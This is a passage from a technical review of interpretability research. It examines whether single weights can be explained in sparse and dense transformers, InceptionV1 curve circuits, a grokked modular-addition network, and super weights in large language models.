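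To score a candidate $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except at the positions where $f$ holds. They also do the reverse, keeping the weight only where $f$ does not hold. Write $\mathrm{CE}_0$ for the cross-entropy loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ for the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ for the two partial removals. With $\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0$,

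$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \mathrm{inverse}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \min\big(\mathrm{recovery}(f),\; 1 - \mathrm{inverse}(f)\big)$$

Take an invented weight in a Python model, with a predicate that holds when the current token is "return", at 2% of positions:

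| Where the weight is active | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.34000 | |
| Nowhere | 2.34040 | $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ = 0.00040 |
| Only at "return" | 2.34006 | recovery = 1 − 0.00006/0.00040 = 0.85 |
| Everywhere except "return" | 2.34032 | inverse = 1 − 0.00032/0.00040 = 0.20 |

The score is the smaller of 0.85 and 0.80, so 0.80. The threshold is 0.75, and this predicate passes.

The inverse adds little information beyond the recovery, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim introduce it to guard against predicates that are too broad. A predicate that is always true still gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. If removing the weight at one position changed only the prediction at that position, the effects of the two partial removals would add up to the full effect. Recovery and inverse would then sum to 1, and the score would equal the recovery. Attention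 carries part of the effect to later positions, so the sum can differ from 1, but it stays close to 1 in the printed examples (96% and 10% for one weight, 79% and 19% for another).

The cap on coverage excludes it, because a predicate may hold at no more than half of all positions. A predicate that holds at a random half scores about 0.5. In effect, a weight passes if a short program can pick out half of the text or less that accounts for at least three quarters of the weight's net effect on the loss. This is a fairly loose standard, although many of the successful predicates hold at far fewer positions than the cap allows.

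The best of 100 candidates may also fit the text it was chosen on by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut each collection of text into 12 slices. They use the first slice to write and choose the predicate, another to check it, and the remaining ten to score it again. A weight counts as robustly explained if its average score over those ten is at least 0.75 and is more than two standard errors from a "not interpretable" baseline. Suppose the invented weight scores between 0.72 and 0.84 on the ten slices, with an average of 0.79 and a standard error of 0.012. It passes, even if two of the slices score below 0.75.

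### What passed

| Model | Same text | One held-out slice | Ten held-out slices (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, weight-sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, weight-sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the check gets stricter. The sparse story model's rate is 1.6 times that of its dense twin on the text that produced the predicates, and more than six times on ten fresh slices. Much of the dense models' apparent success was due to chance in the choice of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimate that 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persists across slices in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

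The sparse models' rates also fall considerably between one slice and ten, and the Python model's rate falls by more than half. The abstract nevertheless says that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. This range matches no column of the results, and the paper does not show how it was calculated. The nearest figure in the text is 20 to 30%, for nonzero weights whose removal changes the loss a lot. Another version of the abstract, published by the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These are the results for a single held-out slice. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the ones to quote, since they come from the strictest check.

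The share of weights with a short explanation depends on which model writes the predicates. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-4o, the rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models found more explanations. The order of the four transformers stayed the same, so the ranking is much better supported than any single percentage.

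Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as explained and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. But in the Python model, zeros make up about 99% of all parameters and robustly explained weights only about 0.15%. In the sparse story model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights are explained, which is only 0.19% of all its weights if the MLP layers are about as sparse as the whole network. In the dense story model, nearly all weights are nonzero and 1.5% of those are explained. On that assumption, the dense model has roughly eight times as many explained weights as the sparse one, but also vastly more unexplained ones. Sparse training therefore makes a network easier to interpret mainly by reducing the number of nonzero weights that need explaining.

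### Examples from the sparse models

One of the clearest cases is a weight in the Python model that matters at the words "import" and "from", which begin lines that load code from elsewhere. Removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.00042. A predicate that checks for those two words has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

Another neuron in the same model responds mostly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the pipeline gives each its own predicate, including separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations would label it a digit detector. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mark any score whose weight changes the loss by less than 0.00001, because the ratio is mostly noise at that size.

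A neuron in the sparse story model shows more clearly what examining the weights adds to examining the activation. Its activation is high on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and strongly negative on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but 66 of them have effects too small to measure. Of the 20 strongest, six raise the activation at verbs of speech, three lower it at verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven affect it at commas and full stops. In these stories "is" and "are" tend to come just after punctuation, which explains much of the negative response to them. The activation combines these contributions into a single number, so it cannot show them separately.

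Not all 20 descriptions pass the test. The weight labelled as responding to "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, and its label is based on its resemblance to its neighbours. A weight that matters at "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count it among the strongest, although elsewhere they treat a recovery above 1 as a sign of numerical problems. Such a value can also mean that the weight helps at "as" and is slightly harmful elsewhere.

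### Whether superposition explains the gap

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute the difficulty of explaining single weights in dense models to superposition, with rare exceptions to this difficulty such as super weights (single weights that a language model cannot do without). Superposition is a reasonable explanation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies a clear case of interference in a trained one-layer transformer, where a large virtual weight favours "utions" after "IN", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. But a dense model could also do badly on the single-weight test for other reasons.

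The choice of coordinates could also explain the low rates in dense models. Because the residual stream can be rotated freely, most weights in a dense model would probably fail the test even if its features were all perpendicular. Weight-sparse training removes this freedom, because a rotation would turn most of the zeros into nonzero numbers. The low rates are therefore good evidence that single weights are the wrong units to interpret, but we can't tell from them whether the cause is superposition or rotation.

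Effect size is another difficulty. In both sparse models a substantial group of weights changes the loss by at least 0.0001 when removed, and about a quarter of these are robustly explained. The dense story model has hardly any weights of this size, and the Pythia-70m sample has none. Small effects are harder to measure for a reason that more careful arithmetic would not fix. If $g_p$ and $h_p$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss at position $p$ with respect to a weight $w$, removing the weight changes the loss there by approximately

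$$\Delta L_p \approx -w\,g_p + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 h_p$$

Near the end of training, $g_p$ averages close to zero, so the first term mostly cancels across the text and only the second contributes to $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$. Halving the weight halves the fluctuation from token to token but divides the average effect by four. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and it takes a lot of data to tell even whether it helps on balance.

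Some dense weights may therefore have a simple role that ten slices of text are too few to confirm. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim address this in part by comparing weights with similar effects, and report that the sparse models do better in every group. But this comparison is limited, because almost no dense weights have large effects and the scores are noisiest for weights with small effects. The figures of 1.5% and 0.4% are therefore poor estimates of the share of dense weights with a simple role, though there is no reason here to think the true share is large.

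A dense network might also spread each job over many weights without giving any weight several jobs. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic rules and silenced their weights one at a time. They then kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule. In networks trained without a penalty on nonzero weights, keeping about a quarter of the weights did not fully preserve the rule. With a strong penalty, a much smaller set kept accuracy close to that of the full network. But the penalty also made the important weights more specific to single rules, especially in the deepest layer, so each rule in the unpenalised networks relied on more weights and shared more of them with other rules. Spreading probably accounts for part of the gap between the story models, but the single-weight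 test cannot measure how much.

The two story models also differ in more than the number of zeros, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim match them on architecture and training text but do not report matching their loss. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses tighter controls to study neurons in a model that lets only a few be active at once. Automatic descriptions of its neurons reach an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for one of the same width. Guessing gives 0.5. Sparse activations themselves therefore seem to make neurons easier to describe, which makes a similar benefit from sparse weights plausible but does not demonstrate it.

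Removing one weight at a time also misses joint effects. If two weights do the same job and either is sufficient, removing one changes nothing, so both look useless. This happens regularly with larger components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts of a model adjust when an earlier part is missing, so ablation understates the earlier part's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a whole circuit first and finds that components that had looked weak then become important. If dense models have more of this redundancy, their rates understate how much structure they contain. That still would not justify treating the single weight as a unit, because the role would belong to the group.

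The predicates use only nearby tokens. One weight in the Python model discourages a closing quotation mark while a string is open. A predicate that uses only the current token cannot distinguish an opening mark from a closing one, and the best such predicate scores −0.98. Allowing predicates to use up to eight earlier tokens raises the best score to 0.83. They would still fail to explain a weight that depends on the subject of a sentence, or on something fifty tokens earlier. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore call their rates a lower bound on what the method could find. The limitation may also favour the sparse models, since Python code and simple stories probably suit short token rules better than the varied text that Pythia-70m was trained on.

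A predicate describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The "import" weight might make the right module name more likely or some wrong continuation less likely, and its predicate would be the same. Passing also doesn't show that a weight has only one role. Many predicates are lists of tokens, and one reported example checks for "th", "ode" or "b". A weight that serves three unrelated features could pass with a list like that, while a weight with one simple function that matters throughout the text would fail because of the coverage cap. The pass rate therefore measures how easily someone can predict where a weight matters, and only indirectly how many features share it.

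## Two networks whose weights were read by hand

Very few single weights in a dense transformer passed the test in the previous section, yet researchers have read large parts of two dense networks by hand. The two are InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, and a one-layer transformer that adds numbers. The weights of both networks became readable once researchers had found suitable units, which they did in quite different ways.

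### A convolutional weight as a spatial rule

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in an image. If $a_i(x, y)$ is the activation of input neuron $i$ at position $(x, y)$, then output neuron $o$ receives

$$z_o(x, y) = \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W_{o,i}(u, v)\; a_i(x+u,\, y+v)$$

The weights between one input neuron and one output neuron form a small grid, often 5 by 5. Each weight sets how strongly activity in the input neuron at that offset excites or inhibits the output neuron.

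Researchers often print the first layer's weights as pictures, because those weights connect directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains that people rarely did the same for deeper layers because they first had to work out what the neurons at both ends of each weight detect. They can do this with feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a neuron. Researchers then check the result against photographs that activate the same neuron. This took a lot of work. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

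One neuron in a middle layer detects cars. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the grid and wheels in the lower part. Here is an invented 3-by-3 version:

$$W_{\text{window}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.1 & -0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & -0.1 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A car with one window at the top centre and wheels in the two bottom corners contributes $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6$. The same car upside down contributes $-0.1 - 0.1 - 0.1 = -0.3$, which the ReLU turns into zero. Anyone who knows what the two input neurons detect can read this rule off the grids and predict the response even to an arrangement that appears in no photograph.

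Reading the weights also lets researchers predict how an edit will change the network's behavior. Olah reports that after his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals.

### Curve detectors and their replacement

The most thorough reading is of a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces them back to simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5-by-5 grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

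When the orientation of the later neuron changes, the pattern of weights rotates with it. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. Anyone who understands one member of the family can get the others by rotation. The whole curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and this symmetry reduces what a reader has to understand by a factor of roughly 50.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their reading of the weights by writing a short Python program that filled in an empty network according to their description, for hundreds of neurons over five layers. They then showed synthetic curves to the hand-made network and the original and compared the responses. The hand-made neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. Synthetic curves are an easier test than photographs, and the hand-made network handles colours and textures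 less well.

The replacement is good evidence that the described weights are enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that the remaining weights do nothing. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Voss and colleagues, who generally look at the largest weights first, say they do not know how much the small ones contribute.

Even in the best-understood part of InceptionV1, the weights that could be read were often products of stored weights. Many of these neurons sit behind a bottleneck, where one set of weights compresses the previous layer into fewer neurons and a second set applies the spatial grid. The published grids are the product of the two sets, which gives virtual weights between neurons but leaves out the ReLU in the middle. Voss and colleagues recommend skipping the bottleneck because its neurons are often polysemantic.

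Skipping a ReLU can hide a connection completely. Some neurons detect fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against an unfocused background. A later boundary detector accepts either arrangement. In a simplified version, let $l$ and $r$ be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l - r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l) = |l - r|$$

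The boundary detector depends on $l$, but multiplying out the weights gives $l$ a total weight of $1 - 1 = 0$. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in the real network.

### Cars among the dogs

The car neuron is easy to interpret, but its connections to the next layer are not. In that layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of building another dedicated car detector. If we read these weights like the earlier grids, a positive weight from the car neuron to a dog neuron would wrongly suggest that cars are evidence for dogs.

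Olah and colleagues call this superposition. As in the toy networks, sharing does little harm here because cars and dogs seldom appear together. The network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed it with other features, which counts against the idea that cars and dogs were simply hard to separate.

In principle, one can still read the connection by treating the car feature in the next layer as a direction across many neurons. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are row vectors for the feature directions in two adjacent layers, the weight between them is $n_1 W n_2^T$. This weight is a single entry of $W$ when each feature is one neuron, but calculating it for a spread-out feature requires the whole direction, which inspecting neurons one at a time does not reveal.

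Later work found that the neurons were an incomplete set of units even for curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which learn sparse dictionaries, to the early layers. It found additional curve detectors at orientations missing from the known family and split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to describe. The original reading of the curve neurons can still be correct, but listing a network's neurons is evidently not the same as listing its features.

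Some recent work on vision models still uses neurons as the units of analysis but measures their connections differently. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from a chosen image and finds circuits in the image classifier ResNet50 by scoring the links between neurons with a measure of sensitivity. This automates much of the labour, but a circuit found from one image lacks the broad coverage of inputs that makes reading weights attractive.

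### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The inputs run from 0 to 112, and sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so $100 + 50$ gives 37. The network has one layer, a residual stream with 128 dimensions, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

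The embedding matrix holds 14,464 numbers, 128 for each of the 113 inputs. There are two reasons why they would look patternless to someone reading them directly. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so each one can hold any mixture of the features that the network uses. The features themselves also jump about. They are waves of the form

$$\cos(w_k a), \quad \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

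With $k = 42$, adding 1 to the input moves the angle more than a third of the way around a circle. For inputs 0 to 5, the cosine is 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00 and 0.63. A stored row of the matrix is a sum of several waves like this.

A Fourier transform undoes the mixing. It rewrites any row $r(a)$ of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 cosines and 56 sines:

$$r(a) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{56} \big[\,p_k \cos(w_k a) + q_k \sin(w_k a)\,\big]$$

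This again takes 113 numbers, so the transform loses no information. Nanda and colleagues then measured the total size of each frequency across all 128 coordinates, which rotating the residual stream does not change. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a non-negligible size, and the later parts of the network used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With inputs in this form, the network can add by combining rotations. Write $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the angles of the two inputs, and $\gamma = w_k c$ for the angle of a possible answer $c$. The attention and MLP layers compute

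$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the output weights compare the result with every possible answer:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

This last quantity reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number adds $k$ full turns to the angle.

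One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the best wrong answer would score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$, against 1 for the right answer. Different frequencies have different near misses, so adding their waves separates the right answer from the rest. If the five waves had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, would score 2.59.

### Checking the formula against the weights

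The output side gives the most direct evidence. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding gives a matrix $W_L$ of 57,856 virtual weights from neurons to logits (the scores for each answer before the network converts them into probabilities). Nanda and colleagues found that

$$W_L \approx \sum_k \left(C_k\,u_k^T + S_k\,v_k^T\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the five frequencies, and the columns $C_k$ and $S_k$ hold the values of $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ for the 113 answers. These are ten rank-one matrices, and the error has less than 0.55% of the size of $W_L$. Each piece has a role that can be stated: $u_k$ reads $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ from the neurons and adds a cosine wave to the scores.

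The identity also predicts that, along $u_k$, the two products in $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ should have equal and opposite coefficients. For frequency 14, the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The output weights of the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 contained almost no other frequency. So the neuron basis was mostly sensible here too, though neurons could be labelled by frequency only after taking the Fourier transform.

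Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their formulas | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the waves in $a+b$ at the five frequencies in the MLP | $5.54 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions that $W_L$ reads | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
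| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of $\ln 113 = 4.73$, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions, which is the most persuasive result in the table. The losses in the middle of the table are so small that the answers are practically perfect both before and after the improvements. These improvements also mean that the network does something besides the formula that makes its answers slightly worse.

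Some of the remainder may come from the way the network learned. During roughly the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the training pairs. The circuit for addition then formed gradually, and weight decay removed most of the memorized solution only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. The weights became much sparser in the Fourier basis during this last phase. Someone who applied the same transform earlier in training would have found the weights far less sparse, even in the right basis.

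### Where the units came from

In InceptionV1, the ordinary basis worked where the neurons at both ends of a connection each had one meaning, but it failed when the network spread a feature across several neurons. In the addition network, the basis came from the mathematics of the task. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and their measures of progress are specific to small networks on this one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn a wider class of mathematical operations, likewise calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition.

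The account has since held up in some related cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating diffusion model to do modular addition with pictures instead of number tokens, and found that the model combined periodic features through the same trigonometric identities. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extended the Fourier analysis to subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as $a^2 + b^2$.

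Multiplication shows how much the choice of basis depends on knowing the task. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that the nonzero numbers modulo 113 form a cycle of length 112 under multiplication. Each is a power of 3, in the order 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. For instance, $9 \times 27$ is $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$, which is 17 modulo 113. A network could therefore multiply with the same trigonometry, using waves that run along the exponents. A Fourier transform over the numbers in their usual order would spread each of those waves across every frequency, and the weights would look as patternless as before. Nobody knows of a formula for predicting text that would suggest the right order or the right waves, so later methods try to learn the units from the network itself.

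## Single weights that a language model cannot do without

Removing an ordinary weight from a language model changes its loss so little that the effect is hard to measure. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang et al., 2024) reports a few exceptions, called super weights. A model that loses its super weights can no longer generate coherent text, and none of the models examined in the paper has more than six. Because these weights matter individually, they look like the best candidates for single weights that someone could interpret in a dense model.

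Llama-7B, a model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, has just one. It is in the third layer, at row 3968 and column 7003 of the MLP's output matrix, so it connects neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues set it to zero and compared the damage with the effect of removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
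|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 | 763.65 |

The accuracy is an average over seven tasks that the model attempts without worked examples. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a perplexity of 5.67 corresponds to an even choice among 5.67 tokens. For Llama-7B, perplexity rises by a factor of 214 on one collection of text and 108 on the other, less than the three orders of magnitude stated in the paper's abstract. The first increase adds about 5.4 to the loss, almost 13,000 times the effect of the "import" weight in the sparse Python model.

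On Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy falls from 73.5% to 0.5%. On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy falls close to the level of guessing, though it sometimes stays above it. For example, the damaged model gets 39.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

### How one weight creates a very large activation

The MLP layers in these models have two input matrices instead of one:

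$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad x = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Coordinate $j$ of the output is the sum of $W_{jk}\,x_k$ over all neurons $k$, where $W$ is short for $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama-7B, both neuron 7003's activation and the super weight are unusually large, so their product dominates the sum:

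$$y_{3968} \approx W_{3968,\,7003}\; x_{7003}$$

Earlier work calls the result a massive activation, and Yu and colleagues call it a super activation. Removing the super weight reduces this activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the rest.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the neuron's activation gets so large, using the similar model Llama 2 7B. For the neurons involved, the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are nearly parallel, and SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. If $u$ is the neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $cu$ its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, then

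$$x_k \approx (c\,u \cdot h)(u \cdot h) = c\,(u \cdot h)^2$$

Doubling an input's component along $u$ therefore quadruples the activation. The first token of a text nearly always points along $u$. Sun and colleagues tried every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 99.65% of them triggered a massive activation, though the same tokens rarely do so in other positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, which pushes it towards $u$. Full stops and line breaks sometimes behave similarly, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

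Most later layers add 100 to 1,000 times less to this coordinate than its existing value. Yu and colleagues describe the activation as staying the same size through the rest of the model, but Sun and colleagues find that a late layer ends it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this is the second-to-last layer. Both papers find that the activation starts in the MLP of that model's second layer.

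This mechanism makes super weights easy to find. Yu and colleagues run the model once on any prompt and record the largest input and output of each $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama-7B, both spike sharply in the third layer. The input spike is at position 7003, which gives the weight's column, and the output spike is at position 3968, which gives its row. They then remove that weight and repeat the process until the spikes are mostly gone.

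### What the activation does

Without the super weight, Llama-7B gives much higher probability to common function words and punctuation. Averaged over 500 prompts, "the" becomes about twice as likely, a full stop five times and a comma ten times. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, whereas the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress such words. But a model that can no longer use its context might well predict the most frequent words whatever the cause, so the change could be a general effect of damage rather than a sign that the weight normally suppresses them.

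To find out how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation, Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, which they report as recovering 42% of the lost quality. That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tasks, the restored model's scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%.

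Restoring the massive activation lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 only from 1,211 to 721. Measured by loss, this recovers about 10% of the damage, well below the 75% required to pass the single-weight test on the four transformers. The super weight contributes to the same coordinate at every token, so restoring one activation leaves its contributions at the other tokens missing. Describing the super weight as the weight that creates the massive activation is therefore correct but very incomplete.

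The best-supported use of the massive activation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The massive activation helps make the first token a harmless target. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. Before the attention layer uses this vector, the model rescales it to a length of 64. The large coordinate becomes about 63.9 and the others shrink to about 0.06, which makes the vector nearly identical to that of any other token with the same large coordinate. Heads can then learn to attend to this almost constant vector by default.

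Interventions on Llama-3 8B support this account. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that blocking what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token removes both the massive activation and the sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that clamping the three coordinates with massive activations cut the share of attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049, although the causal link depended on the architecture.

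Language models can be trained to perform as well without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard one, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Adding a normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8 and about as many sinks. Giving each head a gate that depends on the current input reduced the largest activation to 186 and removed most of the sinks, while the perplexity stayed at 10.1. Models like these presumably have no super weights either, which would mean that a trained model can depend completely on a weight that a slightly different design would never have produced.

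### The replication on ten models

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment. They first checked that a single prompt gives a reliable answer. In the small model OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages they tried. They then removed super weights from five models at coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, and the effect appeared in every one:

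| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The researchers had no published super weight coordinates for the other five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), so they removed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so size alone does not identify a super weight. A weight's contribution is its product with the neuron's activation, so a large weight adds little when the activation is small.

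Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models, but their experiment cannot establish this. They did not look for activation spikes in the five unaffected models, so those models may have super weights that are not among their largest weights. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect this in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They silenced neurons instead of weights in 21 models, and the critical neurons were mostly in MLP output matrices, where super weights are also found. Silencing four neurons raised perplexity from about 18 to 1.6 million in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and from 13 to 380,000 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B.

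The damage often appears only when several units are silenced together. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. It gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three.

Mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many smaller ones called experts and use only a few per token, can similarly depend on a few components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the massive activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B to three of its 6,144 experts. Removing those three eliminated the massive activations and cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 89.6% to 42.4%, while removing three random experts did no harm. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts reduced the average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 75.6% to 1.8%, although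 perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Average loss can therefore greatly understate how much a model depends on a component. But each expert is a whole MLP, so these results do not show that any single weight is indispensable.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the most important weights are the best ones to train. They trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance. Training each weight's neighbours in the matrix as well did not help. Training 4,096 random positions in the same output matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this control with only one random seed. Updating a whole output matrix through a low-rank addition raised it to 68.8%.

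They blame the failure on changing super weights without adjusting the weights around them. But Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the trained weights were large but not super weights. All the runs also used the same learning rate, and a third of the trained weights changed by more than 10%, so smaller steps might have done less harm.

### Important but not a concept

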